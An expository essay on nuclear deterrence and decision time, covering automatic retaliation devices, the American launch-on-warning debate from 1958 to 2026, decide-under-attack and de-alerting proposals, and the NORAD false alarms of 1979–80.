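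The two games describe different dangers. In Schelling's table, each side does best to attack if it expects the other to attack. In chicken, a crash is the worst outcome for both drivers, so neither would go straight on if certain that the other would. *Perfect Deterrence Theory* points out that theorists who use chicken to describe nuclear rivalry have ruled out deliberate war from the start, and so they see accidents as the gravest threat. A guarantee of retaliation can reduce the fear of attack in Schelling's game and still give its owner leverage in chicken.

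A threat can give leverage even if retaliation isn't certain. In the example, a 1% chance of a crash is enough to make a driver indifferent between swerving and going straight. Schelling called this a threat that "leaves something to chance". He imagined a box containing a roulette wheel that has a known chance each day of starting a total war. The owner starts it, shows the rival that nobody can stop it, and says it will run until the rival complies. Schelling suggested that the tactic may be less risky the more automatic the box is, because the rival has less reason to hold out and test the owner's nerve.

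Such a box puts both sides under time pressure. If the risk of war is 1% a week, it is almost 10% over ten weeks and 41% over a year. A device that only answers a nuclear attack has the opposite effect, because a leader can take another week to think without making war more likely, apart from the risk of a misfire.

Governments can also create such a risk without a machine, for example by fighting a limited war that might spread, but they may not be able to choose the odds. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2019), in *'We Haven’t Got But One More Day'*, argue that both sides lost control of the risk in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which many writers treat as a classic case of deliberate risk-taking.

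*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) sorts crises by how strong the incentives are to use nuclear weapons first and by how well leaders can control escalation. An automatic response might weaken those incentives but make escalation harder for leaders to control.

### Switching it on in a crisis

A government might keep its device off in normal times to avoid a misfire and turn it on when war seems near. That is also when a rival is most likely to misread the change. A country planning to strike first would also turn its device on, to make sure it could still retaliate after its rival struck back.

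Suppose B thinks there is a 5% chance that A is planning an attack. B expects A to activate the device 90% of the time if A is planning one, and 30% of the time if A is only frightened. If B sees A turn the device on, B should raise its estimate from 5% to about 14%. If A always turned the device on at a certain level of alert, whatever its plans, B would learn nothing new from the activation. A could also leave the device on permanently, but a device that runs all year has 26 times as long to misfire as one that runs for two weeks.

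The device's effect on B also depends on which weapons it controls. Schelling called a weapon "profoundly defensive" if it can hurt only people and can't damage the other side's forces, because it gives its owner no reason to strike first. A device connected to such weapons can do little except punish. If it instead controls accurate missiles that could destroy B's silos, B has more reason to suspect that A is preparing a first strike.

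A fast response can also leave the rival less time to correct a mistake. Suppose B's test rocket strays towards A. If A's officers would need 20 minutes to decide on a reply, B has 20 minutes to telephone and explain. If A's computers would fire after two minutes, B may not find the right person to call in time. B might then keep its own forces on higher alert, in case an accident leads to war before anyone can talk.

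### One error passing between two systems

Bernard Bereanu's model describes an extreme case of this danger, in which an American false alarm sets off first American missiles and then Soviet ones. According to Marsh, Bereanu assumed that governments would hand more and more of the decisions between these steps to computers.

As the previous section described, Marsh objected that people judged the evidence at every step. Removing those people can let many more false alarms through. If three officers in turn each stop nine of every ten false alarms they see, and their mistakes are independent, one false alarm in a thousand gets through. If machines that pass on every alarm replace two of the officers, one in ten gets through.

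But people can interrupt Bereanu's loop much more easily at the start than later. Before the American launch, the alarm is false, so an officer who doubts it is right. After the launch, a Soviet officer sees real missiles, and better judgement would only confirm the attack. The Soviet leader could still forgive the accident and decide not to retaliate, perhaps because the attack was small or the Americans had explained the error, but the accident would already be under way.

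Errors could also spread from one side to the other without a launch. Marsh criticises models like Bereanu's for leaving out the close connection between warnings, alert levels and the control of weapons. Suppose a false alarm leads one side to send its bombers into the air. The other side detects this and raises its own alert, which the first side takes as evidence that the alarm was real. People might approve every step for sensible reasons, so Marsh's objection is stronger against an automatic exchange of missiles than against the gradual growth of fear that Schelling described.

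### Faster fighting with conventional weapons

Automation could have similar effects long before a nuclear warning. In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues argued that armed forces may need to fight at the speed of their opponents' machines, which leaves people less time to question what those machines report. Combined with automation bias, this could increase the risk of unintended escalation. Autonomous vehicles might also follow nuclear-missile submarines, and better software might help an enemy find mobile missile launchers. A country that feared losing its ability to retaliate would then be under more pressure to act early. Horowitz et al. caution that a disarming strike would require tracking its targets in real time, which limits how much these technologies can do.

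Horowitz's later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that governments may fear losing a conventional war so quickly that they have no time for a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. That fear could make launch on warning more attractive and encourage leaders to give lower commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons.

The essay also gives several reasons to doubt that governments would automate so dangerously. Leaders generally want to control escalation and keep their options open. Armed forces want weapons that work, and they test them. The United States said in 2022 that a person would remain involved in every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and in 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the use of such weapons.

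The point about tied hands also counts against the argument from the game of chicken, because a leader who values the freedom to swerve won't throw away the steering wheel. But the essay allows that governments that fear losing their leadership in a first strike might be more willing to automate, at least in theory. And keeping a person in charge of the nuclear launch doesn't slow the conventional fighting. If automated weapons destroy an air force in an hour, that person has less time to decide whether the war has become desperate enough to justify using nuclear weapons.

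### The event that sets the device off

Much of the difference between a calming device and a provoking one comes from the trigger. The table compares three possibilities.

| Trigger | What has happened if the trigger is correct | What might set it off by mistake | Effect on the leader's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions at home and a dead link to the leadership | A nuclear attack has landed, and the leaders may be dead | One bomb or accident that also cuts communications, or sabotage | The leader can wait until the warning proves true or false |
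| A sensor warning of missiles | An attack is in flight | A faulty sensor, a research rocket or a faked signal | The leader gains no time and may have to hurry to stop the device |
| A conventional attack | Fighting has begun, but nobody has used a nuclear weapon | A border clash, a military exercise or a third party's provocation | The machine acts before the leader faces any nuclear attack |

An automatic device gives a leader more time by letting them wait past the point when they could no longer order a launch themselves. It can do that only if it acts after that point. If only explosions can trigger the device, the leader can let all 30 minutes of a missile's flight pass and see whether anything lands.

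A sensor trigger can act too early to help. By Marsh's timings, a second sensor would confirm a missile attack about 6 to 10 minutes after launch. A president with no device could wait until about 25 minutes after launch, so a machine that fired on the second sensor's report would take away 15 to 20 minutes of decision time.

Its builders could instead make it wait until the 25th minute and let the president cancel. The president would then have the same 25 minutes as before, but a president who couldn't decide would now let the missiles launch instead of holding them back, so any doubt would add to the pressure to act.

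A trigger based on conventional fighting would act even earlier. Its designers would have to decide in advance which kinds of fighting justified a nuclear war, and a machine would have to recognise them in the confusion of a first battle. Schelling's account of limited war helps explain why a government might still want such a trigger. He described Western forces in Europe as a series of tripwires, each with some chance of setting off a larger war, with the danger growing as the enemy moved from one to the next. That might deter an invasion, but it works by making it less certain that the defender would hold back.

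Some strategists have considered this worth the danger, because rivals who are sure that neither will use nuclear weapons may feel freer to fight with conventional ones. Trager (2024) models when this is likely in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, and notes that NATO's supporters spoke of "coupling" a conventional war to a nuclear one. Scholars still disagree about whether the 1998 nuclear tests helped cause the 1999 war between India and Pakistan. If they did, an early trigger might prevent some wars that a late one would allow. It would do so by making leaders afraid to start fighting, but they would have less time to stop a war once it had begun.

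## The American debate over launching on warning, from 1958 to today

In April 1958 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, asked President Eisenhower to agree on a procedure for deciding when to retaliate against a Soviet attack. The United States kept nuclear forces in Britain, and Macmillan wanted to be consulted before anyone used them. Robert Fearey, a State Department official, worked out when the two leaders would have time to talk. If bombs were already falling, they would have none. If sensors had detected an attack on its way, there "might be time" to discuss whether the warning was accurate and whether to launch. They could be sure of having time only if the Soviet Union attacked without nuclear weapons, or if intelligence gave notice of a nuclear strike. The National Security Archive published Fearey's memo with 33 other documents, which show American officials arguing for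 more than twenty years about whether to launch when sensors report an attack.

### Bombers that could turn back

Bombers needed hours to reach the Soviet Union, so commanders could launch them on a warning and call them back if it proved false. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and later the land-based missiles, had a rule called "positive control". Crews flew to a holding point and turned back unless they received a coded order to continue.

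This is the clearest early case of a prompt response that left time to think. It worked because takeoff and attack were separate steps. Only takeoff, which saved the bombers from destruction on the ground, had to happen within the warning time. The president could decide about war hours later, with better evidence. A mistaken takeoff wasted fuel, carried some risk of a crash and perhaps caused some alarm in Moscow. But the bombers went home if they received no order to attack, so somebody still had to be alive to send it.

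A missile launch combines the two steps. In one study, planners at the National Security Council considered the effects of a new radar network that would give about 15 minutes' warning of a missile attack. At the time, the Soviet Union was expected to have a threatening missile force by the end of 1960. The planners doubted that American doctrine would allow anyone to fire "irrecallable" missiles on information from a warning system alone, and they thought it essential not to fire them on a false warning.

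The missiles then became much faster to launch. In autumn 1962, the Air Force secretary told President Kennedy that the first twenty Minuteman missiles, once on normal alert, could all leave their silos within thirty seconds.

### From refusal to a standing option

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told a senator in 1961 that 15 minutes would be enough to assess a warning, confer with the president and launch every bomber on alert and many of the missiles. But he apparently didn't want to launch missiles on warning. According to a witness, McNamara was furious when General Bernard Schriever argued that warning satellites would make this possible. The witness recalled him saying that the United States would never do it while he and Kennedy were in office, even if that meant building 10,000 Minuteman missiles so that enough would survive. In August 1962 McNamara turned down the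 satellites, partly because hardened silos made early warning less necessary.

In 1968, Strategic Air Command planners worried that hardened silos would not be enough against a "pindown" attack, in which Soviet submarines would explode warheads above the missile fields to keep Minuteman missiles from launching. The missiles might survive in their silos but be unusable. The planners called firing on warning "the best military answer" but "politically unacceptable". They hoped that better sensors and faster procedures would weaken the objections.

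Launching on warning also had supporters who wanted fewer weapons. In 1969 Senator Albert Gore Sr. and other opponents of missile defence suggested that the country wouldn't need to defend its silos if it could launch the missiles before an attack arrived. *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (Ford, 2010), a paper by a former American nonproliferation official, reports that their colleague William Fulbright thought the certainty of immediate release would be the greatest deterrent in the world. President Nixon's White House wanted to dismiss the idea as dangerous and irresponsible. As evidence, an aide reported that half of the initial reports from one type of radar were false, but he also noted that a new satellite might produce only one false alarm a year, which would make the idea look more workable.

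Paul Nitze, who was then negotiating arms limits with the Soviet Union, set out the choices in 1970. If the Soviet Union put several accurate warheads on each of its largest missiles, it might be able to destroy America's land-based Minuteman missiles in a surprise attack. The United States could build a first-strike force, adopt launch on warning, or give up land-based missiles and move entirely to sea. Nitze thought launch on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis, but feared that the country might be forced into it.

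Harold Brown, who served on the same delegation, made the best case for the option. A Soviet planner who knew that Minuteman missiles might be launched before Soviet warheads arrived would have to consider that the warheads might hit empty silos, which would make an attack "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition. A real chance of a launch was enough for this argument, so Brown could support the capability without wanting a doctrine that committed a president to using it. The physicist Richard Garwin, who had advised the White House on science, also saw launch under attack as a way to strengthen deterrence. K. Wayne Smith of the National Security Council staff objected that in a crisis the capability might lead one side or the other to act too soon.

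The RAND analysts who calculated the seven-minute climb mentioned earlier took a middle position in 1975. They wanted the United States to be able to launch under attack, so that no enemy could count on hitting the missiles in their silos. But they advised against announcing the policy, and thought the survival of land-based missiles was not important enough to justify relying on "such an awesome commitment".

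Fred Iklé, who headed the government's arms control agency, disliked even having the ability to launch on warning. In 1973 he proposed that both superpowers replace their fast missiles with weapons that nobody could launch quickly. At a National Security Council meeting in December 1975, he called launch on warning "accident prone". Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, replied that command arrangements could ensure that no missile left without the president's authority. Such arrangements could stop a rogue officer, but not a president who orders a launch because of a false alarm. Kissinger and the Pentagon's leaders preferred to leave Moscow unsure whether the United States would launch on warning, and Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, saw no harm in appearing irrational.

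The Carter administration put the option to launch on warning into the war plan despite its own analysts' doubts. In a June 1978 study, the analysts accepted that the option might deter a Soviet attack by making the result very uncertain, but they didn't think it was a good way to keep the missile force effective. Every possible successor to the president would have to understand the warning systems and be ready to decide in very little time, and authority would have to pass to one of them quickly if the president could not be reached. The analysts granted that a president could decide that fast, but thought no president should have to.

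Brown, by then defence secretary, treated launch under attack as an interim measure to strengthen deterrence while the Pentagon looked for ways to make the missiles less vulnerable. The option entered the war plan on 1 October 1979, at first for Minuteman missiles only. That autumn William Odom, a lieutenant colonel on the White House staff, urged the administration to remove it. Odom thought the warning system wasn't good enough to show that the missiles were under attack. The plan also aimed many of the Minuteman missiles at Soviet silos that would already be empty. And if the president ordered a larger strike a few minutes later, the first explosions could destroy the American warheads that followed.

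Odom's point about empty silos weakens the case for launching quickly, even if the warning is correct. By the earlier formula, a president who waits loses little if the American missiles would have hit nothing important. Planners could have chosen better targets, and an earlier review had recommended a broader set, but many Soviet military sites were near cities.

Some also doubted that the option would work. In mid-1981 Pentagon analysts examined an attack that began with missiles from Soviet submarines. They found only 3.5 minutes between the first missile breaking the surface and the first strikes on American command posts and communications. No combination of equipment and procedures could assess the warning, get a decision and send the order in that time. The option could still deter if Soviet planners didn't know this or didn't trust it.

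President Reagan's directive on nuclear policy made the ambiguity a goal. It barred the country from relying on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but required planners to leave the Soviet Union highly uncertain about what the United States would do and to be ready to launch the "recallable" bombers on warning. The directive thus kept the distinction that the National Security Council's planners had drawn two decades earlier between prompt action for the bombers and a deliberately unclear policy for the missiles.

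### Why the option survived

Few of the people responsible for the option said they wanted to use it. In 1982 Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, told Congress that launch on warning had never been American policy, because no president should have to make such a decision in so few minutes. George W. Bush said as a candidate that keeping so many weapons on high alert might create unacceptable risks of accidental launch. Barack Obama called for nuclear planning to rely less on launch under attack. Neither president removed the option, and the National Security Archive suggests they may have wanted to avoid a conflict with the Pentagon.

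Presidents may also have kept the option of launching on warning for other reasons. Keeping it doesn't commit them to using it, and each president can expect never to do so. If a president gave it up publicly, an enemy would know that the silos would still be full when its warheads arrived. A president could renounce it in secret and leave the public policy vague, but Chambers and colleagues see a significant risk that adversaries would find out. The alternatives also require money or political effort. The Obama administration considered putting new land-based missiles on mobile launchers, partly to give presidents more time, but chose silos again. Chambers and colleagues point to the expense and to a long-standing political aversion to moving nuclear missiles around the country.

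Not all critics of the deterrence argument were doves. In 1961 the strategist Herman Kahn doubted that a threat of quick launch would deter reliably, because an enemy might find a clever way to defeat the warning system. An enemy might also guess that "the buttons are not really connected", since no sensible government would run such a risk of accidental war. If so, the option brings danger without much deterrence. Brown would answer that an attacker must be almost sure the buttons are disconnected before risking its country on that guess.

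### How an option can shape a command system

Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, thought the distinction between an option and a policy overlooked what had happened inside the command system. He recalled practising launch on warning a hundred times between 1972 and 1974, years before the option entered the war plan.

According to Ford, Blair argued that a massive strike would have wrecked the networks needed to direct either superpower's forces afterwards, even though both had spent heavily on weapons that could survive an attack. American war plans also required the forces to hit a large set of Soviet targets, which they could do only if the missiles left before the attack landed. Officers therefore designed procedures, drills and equipment around an early launch. It became the main way they expected to operate, although no president had chosen it. Blair saw a danger that a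 president would learn, with minutes left, that the military had prepared properly only for an early launch. He didn't claim that officers would overrule the president.

The political scientist Scott Sagan added that preparing to launch within half an hour risks accidents. Sensors, conferences and crews must pass information along with almost no slack, so an error can move through several steps before anyone has time to catch it. Sagan thought the American system had become more like this since the Cuban missile crisis, as computers and better sensors made faster launches possible. Extra sensors can expose a false report, but they also make the system more complicated and give its parts more ways to fail together.

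Chambers and colleagues give a calmer account, in which successive administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch on warning and have arranged forces and plans so that a president would usually feel little pressure to use it. If an enemy attacked only some of the silos, hundreds of other missiles would remain, along with the bombers and submarines. They also think that a decision to launch is a possible result of the process but not the expected one.

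Blair has the stronger evidence for the Cold War. The drills were real, and the Pentagon's own analysts doubted in 1981 that the command network would survive the first few minutes of an attack. Chambers and colleagues have a better case for the smaller threats of later years, but they also rank sturdier communications among their most important recommendations, because a president who expected to lose contact with the forces might feel pressed to launch. They agree with Blair that vulnerable communications create this pressure, and disagree mainly about how vulnerable the communications still are.

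### Decide under attack

In 2019 Winnefeld proposed "decide under attack", a delayed strike that can be cancelled, and Falcone and colleagues developed the idea in 2023. It is meant to give missiles something like the bombers' second step.

The president joins the emergency conference, as happens now, and in Winnefeld's version can still order an immediate launch if sure the attack is real. A delayed order can cover submarines, bombers and any surviving land-based missiles, or only some of these. Falcone and colleagues suggest that a president who doubts the warning might include the missiles in the order but keep the bombers on the ground, so that their takeoff doesn't frighten the other side. A president who thinks the attack is probably real could send the bombers up too.

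If warheads land and the president survives, the president can let the strike go ahead, shrink it or change its targets, none of which is possible after launch. If the president is dead or out of contact, the forces carry out the order they already have. Winnefeld stresses that a president has made the decision, so the response isn't automatic in the way that Dead Hand reportedly is.

Winnefeld considers the objection that bombers already provide all this. He replies that bombers carry only a small part of the American arsenal, are rarely on alert, and might not survive or stay in contact. He also wants enemies to know about the delayed order, because they would otherwise still hope to paralyse the president with a confusing attack.

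The two versions differ over whether a president should keep the option of immediate launch. Winnefeld keeps it, along with the land-based missiles that make it possible. Falcone and colleagues want to replace the old posture because they think having the option pressures a president to choose within minutes. If they and Blair are right, Winnefeld's version leaves part of the problem in place, because the system would still have to prepare for immediate launch and advisers could still argue for it as time ran out.

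### A false warning and a broken link

Bombers that heard nothing turned back, so a communications failure during a false alarm was harmless. Under "decide under attack," by contrast, forces that hear nothing carry out the delayed strike. This makes retaliation certain even after the president's death, but it also makes a communications failure after a false warning very dangerous.

Suppose an alarm sounds at noon, and at 12:15 the president orders a strike for 3:00. By 12:30 no warhead has landed, so the president knows the alarm was false and has two and a half hours to cancel. Most telephones, radios and command aircraft still work because there has been no nuclear explosion. A saboteur who wanted the strike to go ahead would have to block every way of sending the cancellation until 3:00. That would be very hard for missiles in silos, because an officer could drive to the launch crews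 and deliver it if everything else failed.

Cancelling a delayed order is harder with submarines, because nobody can drive to one and it may not acknowledge a message, since transmitting could reveal its position. Retaliation can succeed if most of the forces receive the order, but a cancellation has to reach all of them. If the delayed order went to eight submarines and each had a 1% chance of missing the cancellation, the chance that at least one would miss it would be about 8%. Sending the cancellation twice would reduce that to below 0.1% if the failures were independent, but sabotage or a shared fault could affect both messages.

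A president might also order a delayed strike much more readily than an immediate one, because it seems possible to take back. Suppose a president without the delayed option would launch immediately on 2% of serious false alarms. With it, the president would never launch immediately, but would order a delayed strike on half of them. Adding the option then reduces the risk only if fewer than 4% of cancellations fail. In the example, sending two independent messages to the submarines easily meets that limit, but sending only one does not.

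The president could limit the delayed order to the silos, leaving out the submarines, but the silos are the weapons an attack is most likely to destroy. That might be acceptable if hundreds of them would survive, as simulations cited by Falcone and colleagues suggest. Another remedy is to tell crews not to fire until they have some independent sign that nuclear weapons have exploded. That would protect against a purely electronic deception, but a crew that couldn't get such a sign after a real attack might not retaliate.

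The table compares what each arrangement asks of a leader who doubts a warning.

| Arrangement | What the leader does during the alarm | If the alarm is false | If the leader dies or loses contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers under positive control | Sends them up | They turn back without further orders | They turn back unless someone else orders an attack |
| Launch on warning | Fires the silo missiles or holds them | A nuclear war or a close call | Missiles already fired continue, and a successor must order any others |
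| Submarines and ride-out | Waits | There is nothing to undo | A successor must order retaliation |
| Decide under attack | Orders a strike for a few hours later | The leader must cancel it | The strike goes ahead |
| De-alerting | Starts preparing weapons or waits | The preparations stop | A successor must order retaliation |

### Relying on submarines instead

A country with missile submarines at sea may not need a delayed order. Its president can wait out the alarm without giving any order that someone later has to cancel. For such a country, a delayed order guards only against the risk that the president and the successors might die, or lose contact with the submarines, before anyone orders retaliation.

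As another safeguard, U.S. presidents during the Cold War gave some senior commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons. According to Blair, those commanders had to wait for confirmation of an attack, but not for evidence of massive destruction. Unlike a delayed order, advance authority leaves a living person to judge the evidence after the president is gone. But it also gives more people the power to start a nuclear war, and it is in force every day, whereas a delayed order lasts a few hours.

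Ford thinks the best course is to make waiting a realistic choice. Governments could keep the ability to launch on warning but remove the reasons to use it, mainly with command networks that can survive an attack. Ford also recommends missile defences, which could stop a few missiles fired by accident and let a president worry less about an alarm of only one or two missiles. Ford believes arsenals had shrunk so much by 2010 that planners shouldn't assume a command network was bound to fail, as it might have in the Cold War. This approach needs no trigger or cancellation, but it is expensive, and a president would have to believe that the network would survive an attack.

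### De-alerting and the race to re-alert

De-alerting means physically changing weapons so that launching them takes hours or days, for example by storing the warheads away from the missiles. A president then can't launch on a false alarm, because the alarm will have proved true or false before any missile is ready. In 1996 the Canberra Commission, an international group set up by the Australian government, recommended taking all nuclear forces off alert.

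A partial precedent for de-alerting came in 1991, when Washington and Moscow removed thousands of warheads from high alert and American bombers stopped standing ready to take off within 15 minutes. Ford thinks this shows little about de-alerting a whole arsenal, because many of the missiles were already due for retirement and both countries kept other missiles ready to fire.

The main objection to de-alerting is that a crisis might set off a race to rearm missiles. Suppose two countries each need 24 hours to put their warheads back. If one starts at noon and the other notices and follows at six in the evening, the first will have six hours in which it can fire and its rival cannot. Each therefore has a reason to start early, and each may take the other's preparations as a sign of an attack. Opponents compare this to the summer of 1914, when Germany's war plan depended on moving before Russia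 had finished mobilising.

Inspection doesn't easily solve the problem. If each side can see the other's warheads, it will notice at once when they start to move and may join the race sooner. If it can't see them, it may suspect that the other has secretly kept some missiles ready, and do the same. Chambers and colleagues add that crews who no longer have to be ready every day would lose practice and might make mistakes when re-alerting in a hurry. The Obama administration's 2010 review of nuclear policy accepted the main objection, finding that de-alerting could reduce crisis stability by giving an enemy a reason to attack before re-alerting was complete.

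The objection is strongest if the winner of the race could disarm the loser. If the loser had a few submarines at sea and able to fire, a six-hour lead in re-alerting silo-based missiles would matter little, because the loser could still retaliate. A country could therefore de-alert its land-based missiles at fairly low risk as long as it kept its submarines on alert. The race becomes dangerous if a treaty also covers submarines, or if one side depends mainly on land-based missiles, as Russia does. That dependence is one reason Chambers and colleagues doubt that Russia would agree to de-alert those missiles alone.

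Both camps want leaders to have more time, as Ford pointed out in *Nuclear “De-Alerting” and Effective Decision Time* (2010). Supporters of de-alerting want to extend the minutes leaders have after a warning, while opponents want to preserve the time they have in the days before one, when a president whose forces are already on alert has no need to take a step that might alarm the enemy.

### American policy in 2025 and 2026

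The United States still keeps the option to launch on warning. The first Trump administration's 2018 guidance, quoted in War on the Rocks, calls for keeping some forces on alert every day and able to launch promptly. One of its stated reasons is to maximise decision time. This follows from the argument against de-alerting, because forces already on alert don't have to be readied early in a crisis. But keeping them on alert doesn't give a president any more time once missiles are in flight.

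In March 2026 Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defence for policy, told the Senate that the second Trump administration would not conduct a formal nuclear posture review. Colby called the first term's declaratory policy "very good", according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*. The Pentagon began a smaller review instead. *Trump's nuclear review* (Creedon, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) described it in May as closely held but likely to have significant effects. In August Colby said the review included re-examining the guidance for using nuclear weapons, particularly the responsibilities of the head of Strategic Command and the authority of the defence secretary (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon wants 'expanding options' for nuclear weapons, officials say*, 2026).

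The review may affect two of the reasons for haste. According to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), Colby wants to put less emphasis on "damage limitation", the requirement to be able to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before it can use them. A president who isn't expected to destroy missiles in their silos has less reason to hurry. But Colby also wants more limited nuclear options for regional crises, which the Arms Control Association (2026) described later in August as a sharp turn towards fighting with nuclear weapons at the tactical level. A president might have hours or days, rather than minutes, to choose among those options, but might have to make such choices more often.

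Supporters of prompt launch still make Brown's argument. According to the Heritage Foundation's *America's Strategic Deterrent* (2026), an enemy can't be sure of destroying the land-based missiles before they are launched, and an attack on them could trigger the retaliation it was meant to prevent.

The government is also spending on ways to make waiting safer. Its planned missile shield, Golden Dome, is supposed to protect the population and guarantee a second-strike capability, according to *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, the written answers Correll gave the Senate Armed Services Committee before becoming head of Strategic Command. He also promised to make modern nuclear communications a priority. Both efforts resemble Ford's proposals from 2010. But a shield could also make a rival fear for its own ability to retaliate, which would give it more reason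 to launch on warning.

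## False alarms, and proposals to have AI assess warnings

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned William Odom, the White House officer who opposed launch on warning, which had entered the American war plan two days earlier. A West Coast radar had picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit and reported it as a missile fired from a submarine. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), Odom told Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, that one of three radars on the coast had made the report "with high confidence". The predicted landing point was in the sea, 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Even so, the call made Odom "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

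### How often officers met to judge a warning

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), the report of a Senate investigation, describes three steps American officers used to deal with such warnings. First, duty officers at the main command posts could call a missile display conference to look at a doubtful signal together. If NORAD's commander thought there might be a threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the forces began to protect themselves. The last step was a missile attack conference with the president, which nobody had ever called at the time of the report.

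Marsh obtained the yearly figures from NORAD.

| Year | Routine display conferences | Display conferences about a possible threat | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

That adds up to 17,796 routine conferences, 999 about possible threats and six threat assessments. Most of the routine ones did not involve a false alarm of attack. Operators keep the satellites sensitive to avoid missing a launch, so the satellites also pick up other heat sources in the atmosphere and on the ground. Officers also met when they moved or reconfigured a sensor in a way that might produce odd readings. Many other signals came from real rockets. NORAD logged every launch it detected, even tests that intelligence had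 announced beforehand. By 1989 its warning centre was receiving data on up to 600 launches a year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Big Hole in NORAD*.

Faulty computers and communications equipment produced far fewer warnings. NORAD spokesmen put the number at two or three a year, although nobody had kept records before June 1980.

The zeros after 1980 do not mean that the equipment stopped failing. Marsh explains that NORAD changed its procedure, so its commander would probably not go on to a threat assessment conference if the sensor site couldn't confirm the warning. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), Bruce Blair wrote that warning failures continued after 1980 but did not trigger alert measures.

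Hart and Goldwater list the four threat assessments of 1979 and 1980. Two began with computer faults and two with real objects: the falling rocket body in October, and submarine missiles that Soviet crews fired for training in March. One missile's possible landing area included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that the conference ended after five minutes, once the missiles' landing point proved to be in the Soviet Far East.

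### November 1979: a test that looked like an attack

On 9 November 1979 NORAD was testing new warning software with a simulated world war. The simulation got into the live system, and screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, according to the National Security Archive. The computers automatically passed the warning to command posts in the United States, Canada and Britain.

*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwarded a report to Carter in which Harold Brown, the defence secretary, reconstructed the next few minutes. Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had noticed things that couldn't have happened in a real attack. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way, but the radars that should have been tracking them had detected none and the satellites had detected no launches, though both were working. In less than six minutes, the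 officers in the threat assessment conference concluded that the alarm was false. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, perhaps because it counts up to NORAD's formal assessment.

By then ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not aboard. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, writes that bomber and missile forces also went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces did. Brown had a reason to sound reassuring, but the National Security Archive's detailed account of that day also mentions only the fighters and the command aircraft.

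Newspapers blamed a technician for loading the wrong tape, and many later accounts repeat this. The Archive calls this explanation a distortion, because the test software's output had moved into the live display in a way that NORAD could never reproduce. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for tests, but its superiors refused for lack of money.

A machine built to fire on NORAD's processed warning would have started a nuclear war that day. The false attack was large and included missiles only minutes from landing, and designers would most want the machine to fire quickly in such a case. A machine that took its data directly from the satellites and radars would have received no sign of an attack.

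### June 1980: a faulty chip

A cruder fault followed on 28 May 1980, when Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. Nobody reacted. The fault returned at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June. The table combines Hart and Goldwater's account with Brown's memo to Carter (Department of Defense, *False Missile Alert*, 1980).

| Minutes from the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows two submarine missiles, then more 18 seconds later, and soon 200 |
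| Less than 2 | The command orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 | The screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles, and the duty officer calls a display conference |
| Shortly after | The Pentagon's screen shows 220 land-based missiles that have all landed already, and the duty officer calls a threat assessment conference |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
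| 33 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

The officers doubted the warning long before the half hour was up. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't follow any pattern a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. Hart and Goldwater report that the Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference also caused the Pacific Command's airborne command post to take off, because the rules required it to prepare whenever such a conference met.

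The cause was a chip worth 46 cents. To check the lines to the other command posts, NORAD continuously sent test messages in the same format as a real warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD's own officers saw nothing wrong because their display received its data by another route and they could not see what the computer was sending out.

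Engineers quickly added an automatic check to catch the error. On 6 June NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the error got past the check. Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,000 missiles, and bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD said at once that it had no confidence in the display, and the alert ended after 17 minutes. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, says the alarm led to another threat assessment conference. Odom's White House memo from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), says the alarm did not reach that stage, and NORAD's yearly figures are consistent with the memo.

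Accounts also differ on the date of the best-known story from these alarms. Odom is said to have woken Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when a third call cancelled the alarm. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places this in November 1979, while Kimball places it on 3 June 1980. The hour fits June better, but Kimball attributes the alarm to software that simulated an attack, which was the cause in November, so the story may combine the two alarms.

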